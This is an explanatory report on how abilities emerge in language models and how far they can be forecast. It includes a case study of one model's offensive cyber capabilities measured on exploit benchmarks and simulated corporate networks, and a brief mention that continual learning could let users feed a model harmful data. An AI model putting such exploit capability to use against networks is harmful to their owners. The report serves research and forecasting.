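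| 2 | 20% | 22% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 40% | 39% | 5% | 90% | 5% |
| 4 | 60% | 56% | 90% | 90% | 5% |
| 5 | 80% | 73% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 6 | 95% | 86% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Laboratory A would report that the ability appears at size 3, and laboratory B would report size 5. Neither would have made a mistake, but the average over many runs has no jump. With these probabilities, a laboratory has about a 55% chance of seeing one clean jump from 5% to 90%. Nearly all the others would see the score fall at least once as size increased. Using the same random seed at every size wouldn't help, because the starting weights it produces for a small network have no meaningful relation to those for a large one.

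A larger test wouldn't help either, because a failed run hasn't learned the method. A researcher has to train more models to detect a rise in the chance of success.

This may also explain some cases in which performance falls and then recovers as models get larger, a pattern Wei had cited against the metric argument. Zhao and colleagues trained 250 models of each size on a counting task and found that the average score fell and then rose as the models became wider. The average among successful runs rose throughout, so the dip came from a temporary fall in the share of runs that succeeded.

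### Clusters in language models and in grammar

Training hundreds of large language models from scratch would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues approximated it with two small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced the weights in each model's final attention layer and output layer with random ones, then trained the whole model further on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. They repeated this 80 times for each mixture, although an appendix mentions 20 repetitions for some of the larger model's results.

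When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most copies of the smaller model scored near zero. At 10%, one group stayed near zero and another scored at least 25%, the level expected from guessing. When the share rose above 20%, all 80 copies scored around 25% or higher. The larger model already did so at 10%. Loss on the MMLU questions also split into groups. For the smaller model at 10%, a statistical test found less than a one in a thousand chance that a distribution with a single peak would look so divided. Loss on the training text had one smooth peak, so copies with similar training loss differed sharply on MMLU.

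These results are weaker evidence than the addition experiments. A score near zero on a four-option test means the model failed to give valid answers, so the main difference between the groups was whether a copy had relearned the format. The copies also shared nearly all their starting weights. The results show that chance can decide whether a small language model regains an exam skill, but not that it decides whether a model acquires the underlying knowledge.

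The grammar experiment shows more about what a seed can change. Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers to turn statements into questions, using examples that fit two rules. One rule moves the sentence's main auxiliary verb to the front, as English requires, and the other moves whichever auxiliary comes first. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the English rule gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" and the other gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" Most of the six-layer models got every sentence of this kind right, but some got every one wrong. Both kinds of model would pass a test made of sentences like those in training. The three-layer models mostly scored around 70% and followed neither rule consistently, so greater depth made the models more consistent but did not guarantee that they learned the English rule.

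### Finding the moment when an ability appears

Zhao and colleagues mostly compared finished models. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) followed models through training to look for what changes inside them when an ability appears. It used Pythia, a family of open language models from the research group EleutherAI, at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each size has ten versions trained with different random seeds. Each version was trained for 143,000 steps, with checkpoints saved every 1,000 steps and more often near the start.

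They chose four simple tasks, such as repeating a string, continuing a numbered list, and working out which of two people receives something in a sentence. For a prompt $x$ with correct next token $y^*$, they defined the point of emergence as the earliest training step at which the model ranks that token first:

$$t^* = \min\{\,t : \arg\max_y\, p_t(y \mid x) = y^*\,\}.$$

On the string-repetition task, some of the smaller models never reached this point, while all ten models did at 160 million and 410 million parameters. The step at which they reached it varied with the seed, but came earlier on average in larger models. The probability of the correct token, which is a continuous measure, stayed very low and then rose sharply between neighbouring checkpoints. (Most checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so a rise spread over 900 steps could look as sudden as one that took ten.)

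Baherwani and colleagues then tested whether attention patterns were responsible. They gave the same prompt to the first checkpoint that could solve the task and to the one just before it. In the earlier checkpoint, they replaced one head's attention weights $w_{ij}$ with those from the later checkpoint, leaving everything else unchanged, including the values $v_j$. After testing each head separately, they took the 16 that most raised the probability of the correct answer and replaced their patterns together. This recovered most of the later checkpoint's performance. The earlier model could therefore already do much of the rest of the computation, but its heads weren't attending to the right parts of the text. On the string-repetition task, two of the important heads had changed from nearly uniform attention to the previous-token and copying patterns that make up an induction mechanism.

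The researchers altered one part of the model and the ability appeared, which is better evidence than a change in attention that merely coincides with a change in score. But the patterns came from a model that already answered correctly, and the researchers chose the heads for their effect on that same prompt. Each main experiment also used a single prompt, and models often learned to handle different prompts for the same task at different times. In a check with several string-repetition prompts, the sets of heads used by the 410-million-parameter models overlapped about five times as much as they would by chance. So the prompts seem to share a mechanism, although a model doesn't necessarily gain the ability for every example at once.

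Baherwani and colleagues studied why attention patterns would be slow to appear and then arrive suddenly, using artificial tasks whose correct pattern they knew. In one task, the model receives 16 random bits and must work out, for each output, whether the number of ones among three particular bits is odd or even. Knowing only two of the three bits doesn't help, because the third is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A nearly correct pattern may therefore bring no improvement, which would explain a long period without visible progress. The total loss fell in a series of sharp drops, and one drop they examined closely came when two heads together learned the pattern for one output.

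The task became much harder as the number of input bits grew. With 32 bits, most versions showed almost no progress after 10,000 steps. Adding a bonus to the attention scores of the right tokens removed the delay. On a hard version with 16 input bits, eight of which mattered for each output, the model had made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, but with the bonus it succeeded in under 1,000.

Adding heads also helped. Baherwani and colleagues suspect that each head searches for the pattern independently, which would connect their results to the rising chance of success in the addition experiments. If each head had a 2% chance of finding a useful pattern, for instance, the chance that at least one did would be 15% in a model with 8 heads and 73% in a model with 64. But on the task with random bits, adding layers either made no difference or made performance much worse.

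### Why total loss can stay smooth

A model's total loss can fall smoothly even if the model acquires many abilities suddenly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) explain why in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They suppose that prediction depends on a very large number of separate skills or pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta. A model has either learned a quantum or it hasn't, and it learns the most frequently useful ones first.

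Number the quanta from most to least common. The model assumes that quantum $k$ matters for a share $p_k$ of all predictions, where

$$p_k = \frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)}$$

for some constant $\alpha > 0$. The denominator, $\zeta(\alpha+1) = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} k^{-(\alpha+1)}$, makes the shares add up to 1. Suppose that each prediction depends on one quantum, and that its loss is $b$ before the model learns that quantum and $a$ afterwards. A model with the first $n$ quanta then has an average loss of

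$$L_n = a + (b-a)\sum_{k=n+1}^{\infty} p_k \;\approx\; a + \frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\, n^{-\alpha}.$$

If each quantum takes up $C$ parameters, a model with $N$ parameters can hold about $N/C$ of them. The loss above $a$ is then proportional to $N^{-\alpha}$, the usual smooth scaling law, even though the model learned each quantum all at once.

Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent $\alpha$ of about 0.083 in the Pythia models. At that value, the millionth quantum would matter for only about one prediction in 40 million, so learning it would have no visible effect on total loss. Yet a model that had learned the first million quanta would still lack the quantum needed for about 30% of predictions, so many rare skills would remain to be learned.

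The amount of training text matters too. If a model needs $\tau$ relevant examples to learn a quantum, it needs roughly $\tau/p_k$ tokens to learn quantum $k$. With $\tau = 1{,}000$, the millionth quantum would require about 40 billion tokens. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) applies the same reasoning to developers who are short of new text, since repeating old text doesn't add examples of rare skills missing from it.

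Michaud and colleagues first tested the idea on a network with 500 artificial subtasks. Each subtask was to determine whether the sum of three particular bits was odd or even, and some subtasks were much more common than others. The network learned individual subtasks abruptly, roughly from most to least common, while its total loss fell smoothly. This shows that the mechanism can work, but the researchers had built the separate skills and their frequencies into the data.

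Results on real language are less clear-cut. Michaud and colleagues followed individual tokens across Pythia models of different sizes. Loss on a few tokens dropped sharply at one size, but loss on most tokens improved at several sizes. They suggest that these tokens depend on several quanta, but acknowledge that learning might simply be smooth. They also had only one run per size, so some of the sharp drops could be due to the random seed.

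They then grouped 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted well, according to which parameters affected each prediction. Many groups corresponded to a recognisable skill, such as continuing a numbered sequence. Baherwani and colleagues later found that individual models learn that skill abruptly. If the theory is right, the sizes of the groups should decline with an exponent of about −1.08. The measured value was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, so the result fits the theory but is not a very strict test of it.

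The theory also predicts how fast loss falls during training. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that these predictions are usually too low, although the theory accurately predicts the effect of model size. A rival "Domino" model, which also assumes separate skills, predicts the same exponent for training time and model size, which seems closer to published results. The assumption of separate skills could therefore be right even if the original theory is wrong about how quickly models learn them.

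In the quantization model, networks learn skills in a fixed order, but the experiments with many seeds show that chance affects which networks learn a skill and when. These ideas are compatible if a skill's frequency changes the odds that a network learns it instead of setting an exact threshold. Two training runs could then have almost the same total loss but different sets of rare skills.

### Whether larger models learn in the same way

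The largest models that Baherwani and colleagues tested had 410 million parameters, while the largest GPT-3 model, from 2020, had more than 400 times as many. Olsson and colleagues studied models of up to 13 billion parameters, but with one training run each. The tasks were also elementary, such as repeating a string or adding two numbers. None of these experiments provides direct evidence that frontier abilities, like planning and carrying out a software project over several days, arise in the same way.

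Even in small models, chance may matter less for some abilities than for the ones Zhao and colleagues chose. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes an earlier comparison of training runs with different seeds. Abilities generally appeared at similar stages across those runs, although a few runs differed substantially. Zhao and colleagues mostly tested models on problems unlike their training examples, and earlier research had already found large differences between seeds on such problems.

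The quantization model doesn't predict how long planning would take to develop. If planning draws on many skills of different frequencies, and each one helps a little, performance should improve gradually. If a plan fails whenever one necessary skill is missing, the score could stay low until the model learns the rarest one. Michaud and colleagues treat skills as independent but recognise that some may depend on others, as seems likely for planning. Repeating a frontier training run with dozens of seeds would help distinguish these possibilities but would be prohibitively expensive. A developer cannot tell from a single frontier run whether another seed would have produced the same abilities.

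## How far new abilities can be predicted, and the case of cyber capability in 2026

How well a developer can predict what a larger model will be able to do before training it depends mostly on whether existing models already do the task better than chance. If they do, a forecaster can extrapolate from their scores. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, credit OpenAI with predicting scores of this kind across a thousandfold increase in training computation. If every existing model scores at chance, there is no trend to extrapolate, and Snell and colleagues knew of no established method for predicting when such an ability would appear, or whether it would appear at all.

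### Extrapolating loss and converting it into scores

The standard method first extrapolates loss from small models and then converts the predicted loss into a score. For the first step, researchers often use a scaling law with separate terms for the number of parameters $N$ and the number of training tokens $T$:

$$L(N,T) = L_\infty + \frac{a}{N^{b}} + \frac{c}{T^{d}}.$$

The constant $L_\infty$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text.

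Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, tested how well scaling laws work when the experiments are small. They fitted the laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and checked the predictions on models of up to 268 million. Earlier researchers had reported that models of 100 million parameters or fewer gave unreliable laws. Lourie and colleagues traced most of this unreliability to hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training, such as how far each step may adjust the weights. When they tried 4 combinations of settings at each size, they saw no scaling law. With 64 combinations the law was clear but imprecise, and it predicted the larger models accurately only with 256. Smaller models are harder to tune, with 7.9% of random combinations coming close to the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

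Cheap experiments can therefore produce a usable law, but a developer can't extend it very far. When Lourie and colleagues fitted laws to separate samples of 128 runs each, the curves agreed near the data and then spread apart, because their estimates of $L_\infty$ differed greatly. An invented example shows why this matters for abilities. Let $C$ be the computation used in training, as a multiple of the smallest experiment's, and take two possible laws:

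$$L_1 = 1.5 + 1.5\,C^{-0.1}, \qquad L_2 = 2.0 + 1.0\,C^{-0.16}.$$

Both laws give a loss of 3.00 at $C = 1$ and 2.69 at $C = 10$, and they differ by only 0.03 at $C = 100$, so few experiments could tell them apart. If an ability appears once loss falls below 2.0, in line with the threshold account by Du and colleagues, the first law predicts that it will appear at about 59,000 times the computation of the smallest experiment, while the second predicts that it never will.

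Lourie and colleagues ran into the same problem when they compared two transformer designs. One was better at every size they tried. The other appeared to overtake it eventually if they let the two scaling laws have different values of $L_\infty$, but not if they assumed a shared value.

The second step, from loss to scores, is even less reliable. In earlier work that Lourie and colleagues cite, as few as 39% of tasks scaled reliably. They also rely on a 2025 result by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who found that models trained on the same data to the same loss end up with the same capabilities, even if their size and architecture differ. This helps a developer choose between two designs, since the one that reaches a given loss more cheaply will also reach the corresponding capabilities more cheaply. But it can't be used to predict what those capabilities will be, and it fails when the developer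 changes the training data. The seed experiments by Zhao and colleagues suggest another exception, since copies of a model with similar training loss scored very differently on MMLU.

Scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to predict for a further reason, which Schaeffer and other researchers examined in 2024. Loss depends on the probability of the right answer, but the score also depends on the probabilities of the wrong ones. Suppose the right option has a probability of 5% in one model and 10% in a larger one, with the rest going to the wrong options and to text that isn't an option at all. If the strongest wrong option goes from 6% to 9%, the larger model gets a question right that the smaller one got wrong. If it goes from 4% to 12%, the reverse happens. The loss on the right answer is the same in both cases. Forecasting the score therefore also requires predicting how the probability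 of each wrong option changes. Averaging over many questions removes some of this noise, but not a general tendency for plausible wrong answers to gain probability along with the right one.

### Learning from many public models

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) used about 100 public models rather than training new ones. Developers differ widely in how much capability they get from a given amount of computation, so a single curve of score against computation would fit these models badly. Ruan and colleagues therefore looked for a few underlying capabilities to use in place of computation.

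They applied principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of scores along which models differ most, to the results of 77 models on standard benchmarks. One combination, roughly a weighted average of all the benchmarks, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. Three accounted for about 97%. Each model $m$ therefore has a short list of capability values, $S_m$, and the law has two parts:

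$$S_m \approx \theta_f \log C_m + \nu_f, \qquad \ln\frac{E_m}{1-E_m} \approx \beta^{\top} S_m + \alpha.$$

Here $C_m$ is the computation used in training, and $E_m$ is the model's error on the task of interest, on a scale from 0 to 1. The constants $\theta_f$ and $\nu_f$ are specific to a family of models and describe how efficiently its developer turned computation into capability. The constants $\beta$ and $\alpha$ are the same for every family, which allows the method to pool the families.

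The second equation produces an S-shaped curve. If steady progress multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7 with each new model, a series that starts at 1% continues with roughly 3%, 7%, 17%, 35% and 60%. A researcher with only three or four models from one family could easily mistake this for a jump. Ruan and colleagues filled in the gaps with models from many families and found that several supposedly emergent abilities followed such a curve. They predicted the stronger models' results using only models weaker than Llama-2 7B, and GPT-4's performance as an agent using only models weaker than GPT-3.5.

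The GPT-4 prediction started from GPT-4's own scores on simpler benchmarks, because OpenAI has not published the model's training computation. Nobody could have made the prediction before GPT-4 existed, though the method could help somebody decide which models to put through an expensive test. Ruan and colleagues mostly checked their laws by leaving existing models out of the fit, but they also published the fitted laws so that others could test them on later models.

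The method works poorly for the abilities that are hardest to foresee. If every public model scores at chance on a task, the scores contain no pattern from which to estimate $\beta$. The method would also miss an ability that has little to do with the chosen benchmarks.

### Bringing the threshold forward

Snell and colleagues studied tasks on which all the available models still score at chance. They found that finetuning, which is further training on examples of the task, makes the ability appear in weaker models, and that more examples make it appear in still weaker ones. They measured this shift with different amounts of data and used the trend to estimate when the ability would appear without finetuning.

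Write $L$ for a model's loss before finetuning and $\eta(D)$ for the loss at which the ability appears after finetuning on $D$ examples. Their law is

$$\text{score} = A\,\max(\eta(D) - L,\, 0) + B, \qquad \eta(D) = k(\log D)^{r} + h.$$

$B$ is the score from guessing, and $A$ is the rate at which the score rises once loss is below the threshold. They estimated all the constants from finetuned models, then set $D$ to the number of examples in an ordinary few-shot prompt. This gave a predicted threshold for models that haven't been finetuned.

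They fitted the law to checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter version of OpenLLaMA, then compared the law's predictions with results from the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions. On all four benchmarks, the predicted loss threshold was within 0.1 of the true one. They then discarded the stronger checkpoints to test how early the prediction would have worked. On MMLU, it worked with models trained with 4.3 times less computation than the first model to show the ability. The figure was 3.9 for the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, 2.3 for CoLA (a test of whether sentences are grammatical) and 1.9 for CommonsenseQA.

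These are short distances. Training a model with ten times as many parameters on the same amount of text takes about ten times as much computation, so a warning that extends only to four times the computation would not cover the step from 7 billion parameters to 70 billion. In the mathematics result, one prediction also failed between two that succeeded.

Snell and colleagues tried a harder case, the APPS set of programming problems, which even the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 solved only 0.16% of the time. They predicted that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters (range 250 to 500 billion), but had no larger LLaMA 2 model to test this on.

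Their method needs a set of solved examples, so someone must already have the ability in mind. They also expect that finetuning on one task may help less when an agent has to combine many different skills, as it must to break into a computer network.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. It gave access only to selected partners, largely because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to the DeepLearning.AI article *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic did not train the model on security-related tasks, and the model's security skills came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour.

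This is plausible, because finding a security flaw has much in common with ordinary debugging. But a model can be exposed to computer security without being trained on security tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the training data as a mix of public internet text, public and private datasets, and material generated by other models. Public text includes plenty about computer security. Outsiders cannot inspect the data, so they have to take Anthropic's word that nobody specified this ability.

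The part of the claim about general gains has better evidence. Anthropic combined results from hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, into one capability score and compared the recent rate of improvement with the earlier rate. The recent rate was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier one, depending on which model Anthropic took as the start of the recent period. The uncertainty is large, partly because few of the benchmarks were hard enough for the new model. Anthropic attributes the gains it could identify to advances by human researchers but has withheld the details. It also reports early signs during training that the model would have strong general capabilities.

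Anthropic's own tests soon became too easy. Mythos Preview solved all 35 Cybench security challenges that Anthropic ran, in each of ten trials. Harder public tests appeared in the following weeks. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported Mythos Preview's results on two of them, ExploitBench and ExploitGym. Both give the model a known flaw and check whether it can use it to run code it should not be able to run. Cheng and colleagues work at Anthropic, which ran the Claude models on ExploitBench itself, but the benchmark's creators checked the results and transcripts.

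The most independent results come from a UK government body, the AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026). Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the Institute's expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to complete "The Last Ones", one of the Institute's simulated networks, or cyber ranges. This range represents a corporate network and requires 32 steps, which the Institute estimates would take a person about 20 hours.

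The table compares Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model that Anthropic had released before it.

| Test | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: known flaws reproduced | 83% | 67% | Anthropic |
| The Last Ones: average steps completed, of 32 | 22 | 16 | AI Security Institute |
| The Last Ones: full completions, of 10 attempts | 3 | 0 | AI Security Institute |
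| ExploitGym: successes, of 898 flaws | 157 | 15 | Cheng and colleagues |
| ExploitBench: flaws exploited to the highest level, of 41 | 21 | 0 | Cheng and colleagues |

The new model did better on every test, but the size of its lead depends a lot on the measure. Its score was about a quarter higher on CyberGym and about ten times as high on ExploitGym. On the 32-step network, the average number of steps completed rose moderately, while full completions went from zero to three. This fits the pattern Schaeffer and colleagues described, in which a score that requires every step to succeed exaggerates the underlying improvement. Network defenders would still care more about full completions, because an attacker who gets only halfway may do much less damage.

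The Institute's ranges are easier than most real targets because they have no active defenders and a model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. The Institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens, and performance was still improving at that limit, so the scores don't show the most the model can do.

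At first, Mythos Preview failed on the Institute's other range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial system. In May, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that a newer checkpoint had completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. Shah wrote that the model appeared to have gained new capabilities. However, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) identifies the version that completed Cooling Tower as the one Anthropic's partners received on April 7. If that is right, the released model had the ability from the start, and the Institute's first tests had used an earlier version. The rise from 3 to 6 completions of The Last Ones is also weak evidence of improvement. If two models each had a 45% chance of success per attempt, their totals over ten attempts would differ by three or more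 about a quarter of the time.

### How far ahead of the trend

A big improvement over the previous model isn't necessarily surprising when every new model is much better than the last. The AI Security Institute described Mythos Preview as a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly, and noted that two years earlier the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks.

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks progress in AI, tried to measure the surprise by combining about fifteen cyber benchmarks into an index. Its method puts models on a common scale even if they were tested on different benchmarks. Most of the benchmarks measure exploit development, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. Epoch AI drew a straight line through the scores since early 2025 and measured how far each new model was ahead of it. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead (90%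 interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months).

A forecaster who relied on the trend line would have expected a model as capable as Mythos Preview in about November 2026, with a range of July 2026 to May 2027. That is a substantial error for anyone planning computer defences, but much smaller than that of the researchers who expected Word in Context to require a new architecture.

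Some critics had argued that GPT-5.5 was as good as Mythos Preview. Epoch AI says this is partly because Mythos Preview had two versions, and the early one was close to GPT-5.5. Both models also scored close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks in the first comparisons, while newer tests separated them clearly. The two intervals still overlap, so the index is stronger evidence that Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend than of any exact gap between the models.

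The index was also measured in hindsight. Much of Mythos Preview's lead comes from ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which were not yet public when Anthropic announced the model. Cheng and colleagues explain that no public exploit benchmark at the time was difficult enough to measure the model's full ability. A forecaster in March 2026 could have extended the trend on the older tests, but those tests had ceilings too low to show most of the jump.

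Another trend shows how sensitive such curves can be to their data. Cheng and colleagues measured how much money Anthropic's models could steal, in simulation, from smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. The amount had doubled every 1.1 months among earlier models and every 0.7 months since Opus 4.5. Mythos Preview reached $35 million, $15 million more than the next-best model they tested. But the updated test had only 12 contracts, so one valuable contract can steepen the curve. Most of the $15 million difference arose because Mythos Preview was the only model to succeed on all 12.

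### Doubts about finding flaws

An attacker has to find a flaw before exploiting it, and the evidence for a leap in finding flaws is weaker, although the reported numbers are large. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that roughly 50 partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Among the flaws that 21 notable organizations recorded publicly, Epoch AI found that the number in the two most serious classes was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May.

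Spending rose at the same time, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model. In this kind of search, more money lets a weaker model make up for a lower chance of success with more attempts. A higher count of flaws could therefore come from a better model or from more searches, and Epoch AI concludes that it is unclear how much better Mythos Preview is on a fixed budget.

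Some evidence suggests that earlier systems were already good at this. AISLE, a security start-up, claimed that some small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. But recognizing a flaw may be much easier than finding it in a large program, so this doesn't show that the small models would have found the flaws unaided.

The most striking negative result comes from curl, a widely used code library that people and AI scanners had already checked many times. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw in it and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than earlier tools. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that those tools had already found the flaws Mythos Preview would otherwise have found. That seems reasonable, but it is hard to distinguish a good model from an excellent one by testing them on a program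 with few flaws left. A better test would give several models the same budget and code, including code that nobody had recently checked and fixed.

Epoch AI still thinks Mythos Preview has practical advantages in finding flaws. It produces fewer false alarms and judges severity better. Its skill at writing exploits also helps, because a working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real. People have to check every report, so a model that wastes less of their time could matter a good deal even if it finds no flaws that older models would have missed.

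### Which kind of emergence this was

Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, was only modestly better at cyber tasks than Mythos Preview. On CyScenarioBench, a test of complete multi-stage tasks, it scored 36.7%, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Opus 4.8. By October, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) listed Claude Mythos 5.1 among the models available to approved security professionals. One large improvement followed by a small one is not enough to show that overall progress has sped up.

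In April, Anthropic forecast that rivals would release models similar to Mythos within 6 to 18 months, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models at this level to be widely available within 6 to 12 months. Both ranges include November 2026, when Epoch AI's trend line reaches the same level. Under both forecasts, the whole field was approaching this ability, rather than it being peculiar to one model.

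People have called the ability emergent, and the evidence supports this in only some senses of the word. Anthropic says nobody specified the ability. It knew about the ability before release, because it had used an early version internally from February 24 and its tests had found the jump. The published comparisons can't establish that the ability appeared suddenly with scale, because they are between successive models that may differ in data, training and design as well as size. Opus 4.6 also had some of the ability already, with 15 successes on ExploitGym.

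The case is therefore best described as an ability that Anthropic did not specifically train for, and that arrived ahead of trend in a field already improving quickly. A forecaster who looked only at what Anthropic was training the model to do would have had little reason to expect it. Following the cyber benchmarks would have led the forecaster to expect most of it, but several months later than it arrived.

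## How a system's abilities and role change after release

A developer normally fixes a model's weights before release, but the model can keep gaining abilities afterwards. A customer can give it more computing time for each answer, connect it to new tools or supply data that the developer never had. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call these improvements non-model gains because they don't come from an advance in the base model. The model's role can also change, either because it has a new ability or because people trust it with more.

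### More computing for each answer

A trained model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token it writes. Writing out a long chain of reasoning before its answer therefore gives it more computation, and it can use the earlier steps as notes. Software can also ask the model the same question many times and choose among the answers. Goemans and colleagues call both kinds of improvement inference gain, because engineers use "inference" to mean running a trained model.

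Sampling many answers from a model and choosing the most common one can make the result much more accurate without changing the model's weights. Suppose a model gets a problem right in 40% of its attempts, and no single wrong answer appears in more than 10%. One attempt will probably be wrong, but the most common answer among 50 independent attempts will be right more than 99% of the time. The method fails when the model gives a particular wrong answer more often than the right one, because the vote will then select the wrong answer.

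Goemans and colleagues cite a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that performed on par with larger reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3-mini, by using recursive self-aggregation, a technique in which a model repeatedly merges its own draft answers. They also cite DeepSeek-V3.2, which beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several well-known benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. The DeepSeek result is harder to interpret because the two models also differ in their training.

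Extra reasoning did little for earlier models. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, later made extra reasoning more useful, so how much a model gains from it depends partly on how the developer trained the model.

### Tools, scaffolds and restricted assets

AI systems can gain abilities after release from the software people build around a model. This software, called a scaffold, gives the model a task and a list of tools, and the model replies with a request, such as a command to run a program. The scaffold carries out the request, adds the result to the text and lets the model continue. A model that could otherwise only predict whether its code works can then run the code, read the error message and try again.

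Google DeepMind's Big Sleep gave a language model a code browser and a debugger. Goemans and colleagues, several of whom work at Google DeepMind, describe it as the first agent of its kind to discover a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's maker. They give no score for the same model without those tools, so the example shows a new ability but not how much the tools contributed. They also think most products built on frontier models add nothing important to what the models can do. The exceptions matter because the developer may not find the best scaffold before release, and others can easily copy a good one once it is published.

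Asset gain comes from combining a model with something its developer and testers don't have, such as classified data on pathogens, a government's list of undisclosed software flaws or specialised hardware. These assets are restricted, so public measurements of the gains are lacking. Goemans and colleagues' closest evidence is earlier research in which specialised data improved performance as much as using a thousand times more training computation would. That research did not involve secret government data, so it only suggests how large an asset gain could be.

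### Converting gains into training computation

The thousandfold figure is a compute-equivalent gain, a measure from *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023). The measure is how much more training computation would have produced the same improvement, which makes it possible to compare improvements that help with different tasks.

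Let $S(C)$ be the score of an ordinary model trained with computation $C$, and $S^{+}(C)$ the score of the same model with the enhancement. The compute-equivalent gain is the number $G$ for which

$$S(G \times C) = S^{+}(C).$$

Suppose that ordinary models gain 10 percentage points on some test with every tenfold increase in computation, and that a web browser raises one model's score from 40% to 47%. Then

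$$G = 10^{(47-40)/10} = 10^{0.7} \approx 5,$$

so the browser is worth as much on this test as five times the training computation. An improvement of 13 points would be worth about 20 times.

Davidson and colleagues reviewed published results on tool use, prompting, scaffolding, methods of choosing among solutions, and methods of generating data. Most of the enhancements were worth more than a fivefold increase in training computation, and some more than a twentyfold increase. They were also cheap, with fine-tuning typically costing less than 1% of the original training. (Fine-tuning does adjust the weights, so the model isn't strictly unchanged, but nobody has had to train a new base model.)

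$G$ describes an enhancement only on a particular task, since a calculator might bring an enormous gain on arithmetic and none on translation. It also requires scores that rise with computation. If every ordinary model scores at chance, no value of $G$ will match the enhanced score. Multiplying the gains from two enhancements is not safe either, because both may correct the same mistakes.

Even so, a fivefold gain is large compared with how far ahead anyone can forecast. Snell and colleagues' longest forecast covered only a 4.3-fold increase in training computation. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but an ordinary enhancement could plausibly bring a system to the limit of that forecast.

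### Robots, continual learning and wide use

Goemans and colleagues expect three other sources of change to matter more in future, but report no measured gains from them. The simplest is embodiment, in which a model controls a robot. A false statement that would only mislead a reader could then cause a physical accident.

Continual learning would let a model keep acquiring knowledge while in use, usually by changing its weights. Most current language models don't do this, partly because learning a new task often makes a network worse at old ones. If developers solve this problem, a model could adapt to its users. But it could also lose some of its safety training by accident, or a malicious user could feed it harmful data.

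Wide use of a model can have effects that no single copy would produce. If many banks relied on the same model, one subtle flaw could affect all of them at once, and agents that respond to one another in a market could turn a small error into a large one. Large numbers of agents already work together in some places. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time in August 2026. This figure doesn't measure what the agents could do collectively.

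### Whether the base model still sets the limit

Goemans and colleagues consider the objection that a scaffold can achieve only what the base model allows. In support of this objection, most of the impressive demonstrations, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier. In the scratchpad experiment by Nye and colleagues, writing out intermediate steps helped only models above a certain size. Goemans and colleagues also acknowledge that elaborate scaffolds may add more to a strong model than to a weak one.

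They reply that non-model gains let more people reach a dangerous level of ability, even if the highest level still depends on the best base models. They therefore want to supplement model oversight, not replace it. This seems right, but they concede a good deal. In the Qwen result, for example, a small model reached the level of larger ones without passing the frontier.

The objection is weaker for a model that is already on sale. As long as its weights stay fixed, any further ability it shows must come from improvements outside the model. The base model limits these improvements, but nobody knows the limit in advance.

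### How much work people hand over

Evidence about changing roles comes mainly from the companies that sell the systems. In the January edition of its Economic Index, a regular report on how people use its Claude models, Anthropic (2026) says it asks Claude set questions about anonymised transcripts. OpenAI also uses language models to sort messages, so no person has to read them. Both companies check some of the results, but outsiders can't repeat the analysis on the same conversations because they are private.

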